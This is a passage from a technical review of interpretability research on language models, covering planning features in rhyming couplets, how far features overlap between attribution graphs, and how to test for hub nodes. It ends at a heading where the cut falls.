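In one of Patel and colleagues' checks on the labels, a language model given the evidence for a feature picked the right description out of ten 79.9% of the time, against 10% by chance. In another, a model given the description of a supernode identified which of ten features belonged to it 93.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for supernodes made by people. The nine wrong options in the second test were features that the pipeline had left ungrouped, so the score measures how well a description separates a group from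 ungrouped features. A supernode of five different "say a capital" features could score very well even if the five were not interchangeable. For arithmetic prompts, Patel and colleagues found the labels too coarse to capture the structure known from earlier work.

### Planning a rhyme

The best-known planning features come from a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it got to the end of the line. When they traced the graph back from "rabbit", they found that an important part of the circuit was on the new-line token, before the second line had begun:

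1. Features on the word "it" activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et".
2. The rhyme features activate features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit" on the new-line token.
3. The candidate-word features feed "say rabbit" features on the last token before the rhyme.
4. The "say rabbit" features promote the output "rabbit".

The planned word also affects the words before it. In a second graph, traced back from "like", the same "rabbit" features promote features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model worded the line differently, writing, for example, "His hunger was a powerful habit".

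To find out where the plan matters, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and switched on a "green" feature, at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they did this on the new-line token. Suppression could hardly have worked elsewhere, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only on that token. The "green" feature is more informative because they could inject it at any token, and it had no effect at the other positions.

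Planned-word features appeared in about half of the poems examined. In the other half, the CLT may have lacked features for the planned words, or the model may not have planned. In a separate test on a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" and "green" features led the model to end its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The new lines often led up to the word naturally, as in "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the sample lines for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

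The 25 poems are the best evidence that Haiku has a common planning role. The same two features worked in poems that had nothing to do with rabbits or the colour green, so the computation that uses the plan later in the line seems to work even with a word it would not normally have received. But the researchers inserted the features, so the experiment doesn't show that these two, or any others, occur naturally on the new-line tokens of many poems.

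The "green" feature isn't specialised for planning, either. It came from another poem, where it represented a planned word, but it fires on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. It counts as a planning feature in that poem because it is active on the new line and affects the end of the next line. A count of graphs containing it would mix poems that end in "green" with ordinary descriptions of grass. Two poems with unrelated planned words would probably have different planned-word features, even if the model planned both in the same way.

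### Planning in open models

Hanna and Ameisen used a strict definition of planning when they looked for it in the Qwen-3 models. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write both that word (forward planning) and a context that suits it (backward planning). Being able to read the future word from the model's activations is not enough to show planning.

Their simplest task is to choose between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because the word after that is "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model has features for accountants that are active on "is" and feed "say a/an" features. Switching off such planned-word features made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the activations of the planned-word features by five made "an" much more likely. These effects were much weaker when the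 researchers froze all the other features, so the planned-word features work partly through intermediate ones.

As in Haiku, the planned-word features appear to represent the word in general, whether or not the model is planning to use it. In a Spanish version of the task, where the model must choose between "el" and "la", these features fired on the English translation of the planned noun, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen had less success with that task.

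In the couplets, by contrast, the 14-billion-parameter model didn't usually plan the rhyming word at the start of the second line, though it rhymed about 60% of the time. Features for the sound of the rhyme are active at the end of the first line. Near the end of the second line, "near end of line" features make the model attend to the first line and carry the sound forward. Qwen-3 often represents a rhyme such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, so a consonant feature could recur in couplets that don't rhyme with each other.

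When Hanna and Ameisen steered the sound features towards another rhyme, the larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. However, the rest of the steered line didn't lead up to it, since the model was just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original line when the steering was left on. In a small minority of couplets, they found "say X" features for a specific word active slightly early, such as "say night" before "in the night".

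Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion without using transcoders. They computed the average difference between a model's activations on lines with two different rhymes and added it at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 open models they tested. To look for backward planning, they deleted the first line of each finished couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply that word again. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the second line had been leading up to it.

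The results may conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's partly because the tests differed in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues needed the line to favour its rhyme only slightly more than chance. Hanna and Ameisen compared two lines while steering the model towards the new rhyme, and the steering could have hidden a modest difference between the two lines. They also steered only the rhyme features they found with their search rules, which they say missed some.

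Of these models, Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the new-line token only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used activation patching, which replaces the activations at one token with those from a different prompt. In Gemma 3 27B, patching in the new-line activations from a poem with another rhyme produced that rhyme in up to 63% of samples. Five attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, accounted for most of the effect. The same patch had almost no effect in the largest Qwen-3 and Llama-3 models they tested (32 and 70 billion parameters), although a linear probe could read the rhyme from the new-line token. In such a model, a rhyme feature could be active on the new line of every poem without influencing which rhyme the model writes.

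Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the steering experiment with open CLTs on four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no sign of a plan at the new-line token. Features that promote words with the upcoming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line. Steering on that token had a strong but brief effect. In one set of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line 703 times. The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose only from 21 to 38, and most of the increase came from lines that repeated "around" at the end.

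This doesn't contradict the Haiku result, since the models are much smaller and the method differs. Jacopin searched for features by the words they promote, rather than tracing them back from a rhyme in an attribution graph, and this favours "say X" features. In Haiku's graph, the planned "rabbit" features and the "say rabbit" features are separate groups, so this kind of search could find the "say rabbit" features but miss the planned "rabbit" ones.

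He therefore also patched the whole new-line state in Gemma 2 2B, which doesn't require choosing features. The composed line took on the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases with the patch and 4 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. A poor choice of features is no longer a convincing explanation for the failure in that model.

### Is there a general planning feature?

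A general planning feature would be active whenever the model had settled on a later word, whatever the word was. None of these experiments tested for one directly. Qwen's "near end of line" features are probably the closest candidate, since they play the same role in couplets with different rhymes. But they track position in the line, and a shared label again does not show that the individual features are the same.

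Comparisons between tasks suggest that planning circuits share a pattern but differ in their parts. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that successful planning circuits often have the same arrangement, in which features for the planned word activate other features that shape the words before it, but they don't think Qwen-3 uses the same circuit for every planning task. Maar and colleagues similarly found that two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B carry most of the rhyme information to the second line, but contribute little when the model plans the answer to a question, where another head seems to matter more.

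Automated searches may turn up planning outside these test tasks. Patel and colleagues found a possible case among their Wikipedia graphs. Gemma-2-2B continued a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the prompt never mentions water, and the model went on to write "of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. The river features could equally have helped it choose "Fork", a common name for a branch of a river, without any plan for the words after it. A first test would be to suppress these features and see whether the model still writes "River".

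For Haiku, one could collect the features active on the new-line token across many poems with unrelated rhymes, and discard those that are just as common in unrhymed verse. The remaining features could help explain why some poems have no planned-word features. If one were active in those poems too, the more likely explanation would be that the CLT lacks features for some planned words. If it were active only in poems with planned-word features, the model probably wasn't planning in the poems without them.

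## How much overlap has been counted between graphs?

Studies have found that anywhere from a few per cent to nearly all features or components are shared. The results vary this much mainly because some studies count active features while others count only influential ones, and because some compare near-identical prompts while others compare different tasks.

### One question in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and built a graph for each prompt. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for antonyms lead to features for "large", while separate features track the language of the prompt and help determine the language of the answer.

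The groups the researchers labelled multilingual contain 27 features. Twenty were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The other 10 were pruned from at least one graph because they had too little influence. So 74% of the features recur when counted by activity, and 37% when counted by presence in the pruned graphs.

Both figures probably overstate the overlap between the complete graphs, because the 27 exclude features the researchers considered specific to one language. There is also no comparison with unrelated prompts, so some of the 20 might have been active on almost any short question.

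The shared groups seem to have the same function in each language. The researchers replaced the antonym features in all three prompts with synonym features from an English prompt, and the model then gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. They set the synonym features to six times their natural activation, though the swap began to work at about four times in every language. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" ones, also from an English prompt, produced the opposite of "hot" in each language.

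To see how far this generalises, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and compared the features active on each version. For two sets of features A and B, they measured

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. This ratio is called intersection over union, or the Jaccard index. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common, and it falls quickly in between. Two sets of 200 features that share 100 have a J of 100/300, or 0.33.

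"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports J, the share of active features that two texts have in common, at each layer for translated paragraphs in each pairing of English, French and Chinese. Unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages served as a baseline. Features near the start and end of the model were highly language-specific, while translations shared more features in the middle layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages, which use a different script.

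This test measures activation and does not use attribution graphs. A feature counts if it fires on at least one token anywhere in the paragraph, even if it has no effect on what the model writes. In the antonym example, a count based on attribution graphs would have missed half of the features that were active in all three languages.

Open models show a similar pattern across layers. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and then trained CLTs on those models. They scored each feature by how evenly it fires across the five languages:

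H = −(Σ p_l · log p_l) / log 5

Here p_l is the share of the feature's active text sequences that are in language l. A feature scores 1 if it fires equally often in all five languages, 0.43 if it fires equally often in only two, and 0 if it fires in only one. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in early layers, higher in the middle and lower again at the end. A model trained without any English had the same pattern, but a 4-layer model did not.

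An even spread across languages is weaker evidence than overlap on translations, since a feature for digits could score close to 1 without representing any shared meaning. Harrasse and colleagues also report that language-specific features overlap by 77% to 84% with English ones, depending on how much English was in the training data, and by 89% among the other languages. These percentages describe features in the transcoder rather than the features that appear in graphs, so they can't be compared with the 10 out of 27.

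In all of their graphs, clusters of late-layer features for a particular language drive the choice of output language. A few of these features fire on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language, so the French ones, for example, would probably recur in almost any set of graphs for French prompts, whatever the topic.

### Addition outside arithmetic

Translations have the same meaning, so one would expect them to share some features. Reuse between very different tasks is more surprising, and Haiku's addition features are the best-known example.

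When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path through the graph estimates the rough size of the sum and another works out its last digit. The second path includes the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This feature also fires in tables and journal citations.

Lindsey and colleagues built a graph for one of these, the citation to volume 36 of *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. They recognised five features in it from their simple arithmetic graphs. Two other sets of features supply the founding date, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in years ending in 0.

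Swapping in the feature for 9 + 9 gave 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. Suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the output. Most of the effect was indirect, through the features for the sum, as the graph for a plain addition problem would suggest.

The count of five is hard to interpret without knowing how many addition features could have reappeared. The researchers also found the citations by looking through texts on which the 6 + 9 feature was active, so at least one shared feature was guaranteed. The example shows that Haiku can reuse its addition circuit in a very different setting. Measuring how often it does so would require sampling citations at random and counting how many of their graphs contain addition features.

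The researchers also made a comparison that didn't depend on finding suitable text, by asking Haiku for 36 + 59 as a question in a conversation. The graph had the same set of input, addition and sum features as the graph for the bare sum. However, the two prompts differed only in how they framed the task.

A feature shared by two graphs may not have the same effect in both. In the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", as they would in a plain sum. But they also activate features that represent 9 as an intermediate step, and the model correctly answers 27. A count of shared features would not show this difference.

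### Graphs for facts of the same kind

Birardi and Paulo made a much larger comparison using their Gemma-2-2B graphs for state capitals, products, books and paintings. They reduced each graph to the features that carry 95% of the influence, usually between 200 and 700. Their count leaves out active features that hardly affect the answer, which the translation test included.

They checked whether a shared feature plays the same role in both graphs by comparing the roles their rules assigned to it. The rules use the feature's activation signature, which records which token it peaks on across four or five extra prompts (called probes), how consistently it peaks there, and how concentrated its activity is.

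One feature in the Dallas graph, for example, is labeled "say capital" because it reaches about 63 on "the", just before "capital", in a probe that ends with "is the capital city". The feature also has a weak peak of 3.6 on "is", which by itself could suggest that it detects that word.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Scaffold features stay in the same supernode in both graphs. Other shared features move, either to a supernode that suits the new prompt (from "Texas" to "California") or to one with an unrelated meaning. The table gives averages for pairs of graphs within each domain.

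| Domain | Overlap (J) | Shared features in the same supernode | In a different but fitting one | In an unrelated one | Influence carried by scaffold features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 0.465 | 76.6% | 16.2% | 7.3% | 53% |
| Products | 0.364 | 65.2% | 16.5% | 18.4% | 42% |
| Books | 0.308 | 47.5% | 12.8% | 39.7% | 25% |
| Paintings | 0.286 | 71.0% | 9.9% | 19.1% | 36% |

If two graphs are the same size, an overlap of 0.465 means they share about 63% of their features, and an overlap of 0.286 means about 44%. In every domain, overlap was lower in late layers than in early ones, falling from 0.543 to 0.293 for state capitals and from 0.496 to 0.164 for products.

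These figures probably measure the overlap between graphs for different entities, such as Texas and California, although Birardi and Paulo present them as the overlap between different wordings of a question. They report 1,225 pairs for the state capitals, which is exactly the number of pairs that 50 states can form. The 1,592 pairs across all four domains are likewise consistent with pairing their 97 entities within each domain. The figures are therefore not good evidence of what happens when the wording changes.

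The graphs for the Dallas and Oakland prompts overlap more than usual. They share 148 features, while 55 appear only in the Dallas graph and 62 only in the Oakland graph, giving a Jaccard index (J) of 0.56. Birardi and Paulo place this pair at about the 93rd percentile for US states.

Of the 148 shared features, 29 change supernodes, 15 of them from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento", the most common change. A feature influential in both graphs is unlikely to be specific to Austin. It may promote state capitals in general and get its name from whichever answer appears in the probes. If so, it has the same role in both graphs, and the scaffold is larger than it appears in the table. The naming rules can also cause the opposite problem. Birardi and Paulo think the share of unrelated supernodes is high for books probably because their software has difficulty matching literary names.

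### Swapping features between graphs

Two prompts could share a mechanism even if they have different features for the entities they mention. Birardi and Paulo have some evidence on this from swaps between graphs, which they ran mainly to test their labels. The current version of their paper reports 44,596 swap runs, while the ICML 2026 abstract, titled *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, reports 45,596.

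One swap used a prompt about the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne. The researchers suppressed the features for Indiana and its capital and amplified features from the graph for a city in Minnesota. The model's answer changed from Indianapolis to Saint Paul.

Swaps of this kind produced the intended answer for 72.8% of pairs of states, 77.8% of books, 41.7% of products and 18.9% of paintings. Swaps using random features, matched for number and layer, succeeded at most 7.6% of the time in any domain. The first four figures are the best results from seven combinations of feature groups and a range of strengths. With all groups and the default strength, the success rates were 31.4% for states, 6.7% for books, 23.5% for products and 4.4% for paintings, compared with at most 4.6% for random features.

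Some successful swaps are weak evidence of shared mechanisms, because amplifying features that promote "Saint" can produce the answer directly. Swapping only the intermediate concept, such as the state, is more informative because the model must still find the capital. This worked for 24% of state pairs and 63% of book pairs, but only 9% of product pairs and 1% of painting pairs. For states and books, at least, the model can often use a concept from another prompt to find the matching answer, which suggests that the later steps are not specific to one entity.

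Birardi and Paulo also found that domains with more scaffold influence tended to have higher success rates at the default settings, with only books and paintings out of order. This is weak evidence for a link, because with four domains an ordering at least this close would occur by chance one time in six. The pattern disappears at the best settings, because books have the least scaffold influence and the highest success rate.

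### Why shared wording inflates the overlap

Some of the overlap is inevitable because the prompts within each domain share a template. In a model like Gemma, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The prompts about state capitals all begin with "The capital of the state containing", so their feature activations are identical until the name of the city.

These features may not survive in every graph, because their influence depends on how the model uses them later. The prompts about paintings also share a long opening, "The first name of the painter of", but their graphs overlap the least.

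Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found more direct evidence that shared features can belong to a template. One of their tasks uses sentences like "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to", which the model should complete with "Frodo". They broke down Gemma-2-2B's activations into sparse-autoencoder features and found 256 that ranked among the most important on at least half the examples.

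Removing all 256 shared features left the model's accuracy at 100%, but removing the most important features for each example made the correct name more than 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the template, while the features that select the name vary between examples.

The overlap between graphs for Texas and California is therefore weak evidence of how much graphs for two arbitrary prompts overlap, since those prompts may share neither wording nor task. Palit and colleagues used more varied text for their graphs of concept probes and still found a core of features that recurs across prompts, with more variation outside it. But the graphs they compared all explain the score for the same concept, such as toxicity, which also makes overlap more likely. Tracing graphs back from the model's next-token prediction on a random sample of ordinary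 text would give a better estimate.

### Larger units overlap more

Studies that divide a model into larger parts report much more overlap. In their main experiments, Li and Subramani treated each attention head and each whole MLP layer as one component. They compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters.

They estimated how much each unit contributes to the right answer by comparing the prompt with an altered version that has a different answer. The top 10% of units form the circuit for that example, and the units that appear in at least half of these circuits form the circuit for the task. They then repeated the analysis with individual neurons and, in Gemma-2-2B only, with sparse-autoencoder features. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B.

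| Unit | Number in the model | Average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 234 | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 425,984 | 17.3% | 28.3% |
| MLP neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% | 29.7% |

Large components recur on nearly every example of a task, but they are no more important for that task than for others. Features and neurons are much more specific to a task, but few of them recur across its examples. The share of features that recur varies widely by task, from 41% for addition to between 2% and 5% for logic and science questions. When Li and Subramani raised the threshold for recurrence from half of the examples to three quarters, the share was below 9% for every task.

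Across the five models, the component circuits for two different tasks had an average J of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP layers. Neuron circuits had close to zero overlap for every pair of tasks except two sets of science questions from the same benchmark.

Some of the overlap between components is unavoidable because Gemma-2-2B has only 26 MLP layers. A circuit with 10% of the model's 234 components has about 23, and more than 90% of the components in the model's circuits are MLP layers. If all 23 were MLP layers, any two circuits would share at least 20 of the 26, giving a J of at least 0.77. The measured averages for the two versions of this model were 0.83 and 0.88, not far above that minimum. Each MLP layer contains 9,216 neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same layer without using any of the same neurons.

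*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar result for tasks in which a model evaluates text. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two tasks shared about half or more of their components. Circuits from two halves of the data for a single task overlapped at least as much as circuits for different tasks. This same-task comparison helps show whether the overlap between tasks is high. If two samples of the same task had overlapped by only 0.6, for example, an overlap of 0.5 between tasks would be high.

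The scoring method can affect overlap more than the task does. When Li and Subramani estimated component importance with two methods, the resulting circuits for the same task had a J of only 0.23, less than half the overlap between different tasks under the first method. Overlap figures from studies that rank units differently are therefore hard to compare, even if the units are the same.

### Why splitting hides shared mechanisms

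Counting overlap by individual features can make it look too low. Because of feature splitting, a model may take the same steps on two prompts but use different features, as may have happened in the "during" test by Ameisen and colleagues.

Suppose two prompts use the same five steps. The transcoder has one feature for each of three steps, but it has split each of the other two steps into two features, and the two prompts activate different ones. Each graph then has five features, three of which are shared. The union contains seven features, so J is 3/7, or 0.43, although the mechanism is identical. Feature overlap is therefore better read as a lower bound on how much of the mechanism two prompts share.

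The bound assumes that a shared feature has the same function in both graphs. It would fail for features with several unrelated meanings, and perhaps for features such as the 4 + 5 features, which contribute to the final answer on one prompt and to an intermediate step on another. In Birardi and Paulo's data, 7% to 40% of shared features moved to an unrelated supernode, although some of those moves are probably labelling errors.

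If splitting were the main reason for low overlap, larger dictionaries should give less overlap. Li and Subramani checked this by replacing their sparse autoencoders, which had about 16,000 features per layer, with versions four times as large. The share of each circuit that recurs fell slightly for addition and did not change for the other two tasks they tested. Further splitting therefore made little difference over that range, but the smaller dictionary may already have split the concepts that matter. Nobody has reported the same check for overlap between graphs built with cross-layer transcoders.

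## Do attribution graphs have hubs?

Several research groups have reported hubs inside language models, but they use the word for different things. Some mean a node with many edges, some mean a feature that recurs in many graphs, and others mean a feature that often fires at the same time as many other features. No published study seems to have tested whether any feature in a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more connections than expected for its layer and token position.

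### Ways to measure a hub

Network researchers have several measures of how central a node is, and each would mean something different in an attribution graph:

- In-degree is the number of edges that point into a node. A feature with a high in-degree draws on many earlier features, tokens or error terms.
- Out-degree is the number of edges that leave it. A feature with a high out-degree directly affects many later nodes.
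- Weighted degree, or strength, adds up the sizes of the edges instead of counting them. It has an incoming and an outgoing version.
- Betweenness is the number of pairs of other nodes whose shortest connecting path runs through the node. A node with high betweenness may be a bottleneck.
- Indirect influence is the node's effect on the output through all paths. It can be high even if the node has only one outgoing edge.

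The table shows these measures for the toy Dallas graph. Here, a node's outgoing strength is the sum of the input shares it supplies to its targets.

| Node | In-degree | Out-degree | Outgoing strength | Betweenness | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3 "say Austin" | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| F1 "Texas" | 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.45 |
| F2 "say a capital" | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Token "Dallas" | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.36 |
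| Token "capital" | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Error R | 0 | 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.36 |

The error node has the most outgoing edges. F3 has the most influence and, apart from the output, the most incoming edges. The token "Dallas" has the highest outgoing strength, but only because it supplies 80% of the input to a single feature.

F3's betweenness is 0 because every node that feeds it has a shorter route to the output. F1, for example, has a direct edge. Weighting the edges reverses this result. If an edge's length is 1 divided by its share, so that strong edges are short, F1's direct edge to the output has length 5, while the route through F3 has length 2 + 2 = 4. F3 now lies on five shortest paths, more than any other node. But weighted betweenness depends on how one converts strengths into distances, and shortest paths have no special status in an attribution graph, where effects add up over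 all paths.

### What normalising the inputs does

After normalising, we can identify hubs only by their outgoing strength. Every target's input shares add up to 1, so a feature with three sources has the same incoming strength as one with 300.

The average outgoing strength is also fixed. It equals the number of targets divided by the number of sources, which is 4/6, or about 0.67, in the toy graph. All six sources have outgoing strengths between 0.5 and 0.8, so none is a hub by this measure.

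Outgoing strength counts every target equally, whereas influence weights each target by its own influence. A feature that supplied much of the input to dozens of unimportant features would have high outgoing strength but little influence.

Using raw edge weights instead would mix connectivity with activation, so a very active feature could look like a hub even if its connections were ordinary. A feature's signed inputs add up to its pre-activation, so a large total mainly reflects strong activation. Each outgoing edge is the source's activation multiplied by a connection strength, so doubling the activation doubles every outgoing edge.

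Counting edges avoids the problem with incoming strength, but the count depends on which edges one keeps. If one keeps only those that supply at least 2% of a target's input, a node can have at most 50 incoming edges, but this cutoff doesn't limit the number of outgoing edges.

### Merging nodes raises their degree

Suppose a feature is active on three tokens, and each of its three nodes has edges to ten later nodes. If two of those ten are shared by all three and the other eight are different for each, merging the copies gives one node with 2 + 3 × 8 = 26 outgoing edges. A feature that is active on most of a prompt could therefore become the best-connected node after merging, even if none of its copies had unusually many edges.

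Merging a feature's copies makes sense if the question is what the feature does across the whole prompt. The merged feature should then be compared with other merged features that are active on the same number of tokens. Merging also requires normalising the incoming shares again. Each copy's shares add up to 1, so a feature merged from three copies would otherwise have a total incoming strength of 3.

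Supernodes have the same effect. Merging F1 and F2 in the toy graph creates a node with an outgoing strength of 1.3, well above any other node's, although the computation has not changed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses supernodes as its unit of analysis, and a count of edges between supernodes would favour the largest ones. Dividing the count by the number of features in each supernode would help. This would be practical for at least some tasks, since Patel and colleagues found that their automatic grouping produced a supernode for the intermediate step (such as "Texas") on 97 of 100 prompts about capitals.

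The type of transcoder also affects how many nodes share the edges. Palit and colleagues explain that a per-layer transcoder (PLT) tends to learn a separate version of the same feature at each layer, while a CLT can represent it with one feature that writes to several layers. That feature's node could then have all the outgoing edges that a PLT graph divides among several. A CLT graph could therefore seem to have stronger hubs than a PLT graph for the same model and prompt.

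### Feedforward loops in 99 graphs

Another way to compare attribution graphs is to look for small patterns of connections. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that a node often affects another both directly and through an intermediate node. Biologists call this pattern a feedforward loop: A has edges to B and C, and B has an edge to C.

Michael J. Kenney counted such patterns in 99 graphs from Neuronpedia. The Neuronpedia newsletter *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) lists his tool, circuit-motifs, among its community projects. Kenney described the results in a forum post, which the forum rejected under its rule against work that a language model wrote or heavily assisted. He doesn't seem to have published them anywhere else. The rejection is a reason to check the numbers carefully, though it doesn't show that they are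 wrong.

The graphs had between 24 and 433 nodes and covered tasks such as arithmetic, code, factual recall and safety. For each graph, Kenney counted all 16 possible arrangements of edges among three nodes and compared the counts with those in 1,000 randomly rewired graphs. *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-based Motif Estimation* (2025) gives the usual formula for this comparison:

Z = (C − μ) / σ

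Here C is the number of times the pattern occurs in the real graph, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that number in the random graphs. If a pattern occurs 150 times in the real graph and an average of 100 times in the random graphs, with a standard deviation of 10, its Z is 5.

Feedforward loops were more common in all 99 attribution graphs than in the random graphs, with a mean Z of 25.7. Simple chains, in which A has an edge to B and B has an edge to C but A has no edge to C, were more common in 97% of the attribution graphs, with a mean Z of 19.8.

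Kenney also pointed out two nodes where many paths meet. In the Dallas graph, a "say a capital" feature at layer 14, which he called a convergence hub, is the target of five feedforward loops. In the graph for a request for bomb-making instructions, which the model refuses, a feature labelled "Assistant after unpleasant content" receives input from several refusal-related features.

Five loops may not be many. A feedforward loop ends at a node when two of that node's sources have an edge between them, so a node with only four incoming edges can be the target of up to six loops. The refusal graph has 69 nodes and 876 edges. Placing that many edges at random, all pointing forwards, would create about 2,700 feedforward loops, an average of about 40 per node. Unless the Dallas graph is much sparser, Kenney's figure probably covers only the strongest loops.

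Error nodes could also account for many of the loops. The toy graph has seven, and five of them start at R.

### A problem with the random graphs

Kenney's results don't fit his description of the random graphs, which he says preserved every node's in-degree and out-degree and kept edges running from earlier to later layers.

Some of the 16 patterns contain two nodes with edges to each other, which can't occur in an attribution graph. If all edges in the random graphs also ran forwards, these patterns couldn't occur there either, so C, μ and σ would all be 0 and the Z-score would be undefined. But Kenney reports mean Z-scores of −15 to −17 for five of these patterns, so the random graphs must have contained them.

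The results for loops and chains point to the same problem. In a graph whose edges all run forwards, the three nodes on a path from A to B to C form a feedforward loop if A also has an edge to C, and a chain if it doesn't. The number of such paths with B in the middle is B's in-degree multiplied by its out-degree. Adding this up over all nodes gives the total number of loops and chains, which is 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 in the toy graph (seven loops and four chains). Rewiring that preserves every node's in-degree and out-degree also preserves this total. A real graph with more loops than the random graphs would then have fewer chains, by the same number, but Kenney reports more of both in nearly every graph.

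The most likely explanation is that many edges in the random graphs ran backwards. If so, the result partly reflects how attribution graphs are built, with all edges running forwards. Feedforward loops may still be unusually common, since Lindsey and colleagues saw them in individual graphs, but the mean Z of 25.7 is not a reliable estimate of how common they are.

### The same prompts with two kinds of transcoder

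Kenney's comparison of transcoders may be more informative, because any flaw in the random graphs should affect both kinds of graph. He took 21 prompts for which Claude Haiku had both a CLT and a PLT graph, and scaled each graph's set of Z-scores to the same overall size. The resulting profiles were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.981, where 1 means identical proportions.

The feedforward loop was the strongest pattern in the PLT graphs on all 21 prompts, but in the CLT graphs, chains were slightly stronger on 13 of them. Repeated features could explain the difference. If a PLT has versions of one feature at three layers, and each version feeds the later ones, the three nodes form a feedforward loop by themselves. A CLT could replace all three with one node.

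The high similarity mostly reflects what all the graphs have in common. Prompts with relatively strong loops in their CLT graphs did not tend to have relatively strong loops in their PLT graphs (the correlation was about 0). A difference between two prompts in one kind of graph may therefore reflect the transcoder more than the model.

This also makes Kenney's comparisons between tasks harder to interpret. He found that the Z-scores of 11 of the 16 patterns differed significantly between kinds of task, and that feedforward loops were least enriched on creative writing. But according to Neuronpedia, the open circuit-tracer library began with PLTs and added CLTs later, so a collection of public graphs can contain both. If some tasks have more PLT graphs than others, those tasks could seem to have more feedforward loops for that reason alone.

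### A comparison that could find hubs

Random graphs that preserve degrees cannot test for hubs, even when they are built correctly. If the "say a capital" node has 40 incoming edges in the real graph, it has 40 in every random graph too. Comparing the real graph with them can reveal unusual arrangements of edges around a hub, but not whether the hub has unusually many edges.

A test for hubs has to let degrees vary while preserving the limits set by each node's layer and token. A feature can affect only features in later layers, on its own token or later ones. Suppose an 18-layer model has ten active features at every layer and token of a 20-token prompt. A feature in the first layer on the first token could have edges to 3,400 other features. One in layer 9 on the tenth token could have edges to 990, and one in layer 17 on the last token could have edges to only 10. Early nodes therefore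 tend to have high out-degrees and late nodes high in-degrees, even if the graph has no hubs.

One suitable test would work as follows:

1. Sort the nodes by type and divide them into blocks of neighbouring layers and tokens, such as the features in layers 4 to 6 on the first five tokens.
2. Count the edges from each block to every other block.
3. Redistribute those edges at random among the pairs of nodes that could have them, keeping the number between each two blocks the same.
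4. Repeat this many times, and compare the highest degrees in the real graph with the highest degrees in each random graph.

Suppose a block of 10 features has 60 edges to a later block of 40. Each of the 10 features would average 6 edges, with a standard deviation of about 2.1. A feature with 18 edges would have a Z of about 5.6, which would be good evidence of a hub. Comparing the highest values matters because a graph with hundreds of nodes will contain a few with high degrees by chance.

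Block size is a compromise. If a block contains only one node, as could easily happen in a heavily pruned graph, the random graphs preserve that node's degree and can't show that it is unusual. If the blocks are too large, a node may look like a hub just because it is in the earliest layer of its block. It would also help to compare features with similar activations, since a very active feature has larger outgoing edges, so more of them survive pruning.

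A feature that passed this test on one prompt would be a hub in the graph for that prompt. To show that it is a hub of the model more generally, one would need to check whether it also passes on other prompts.

### Counting connections in a model of cells

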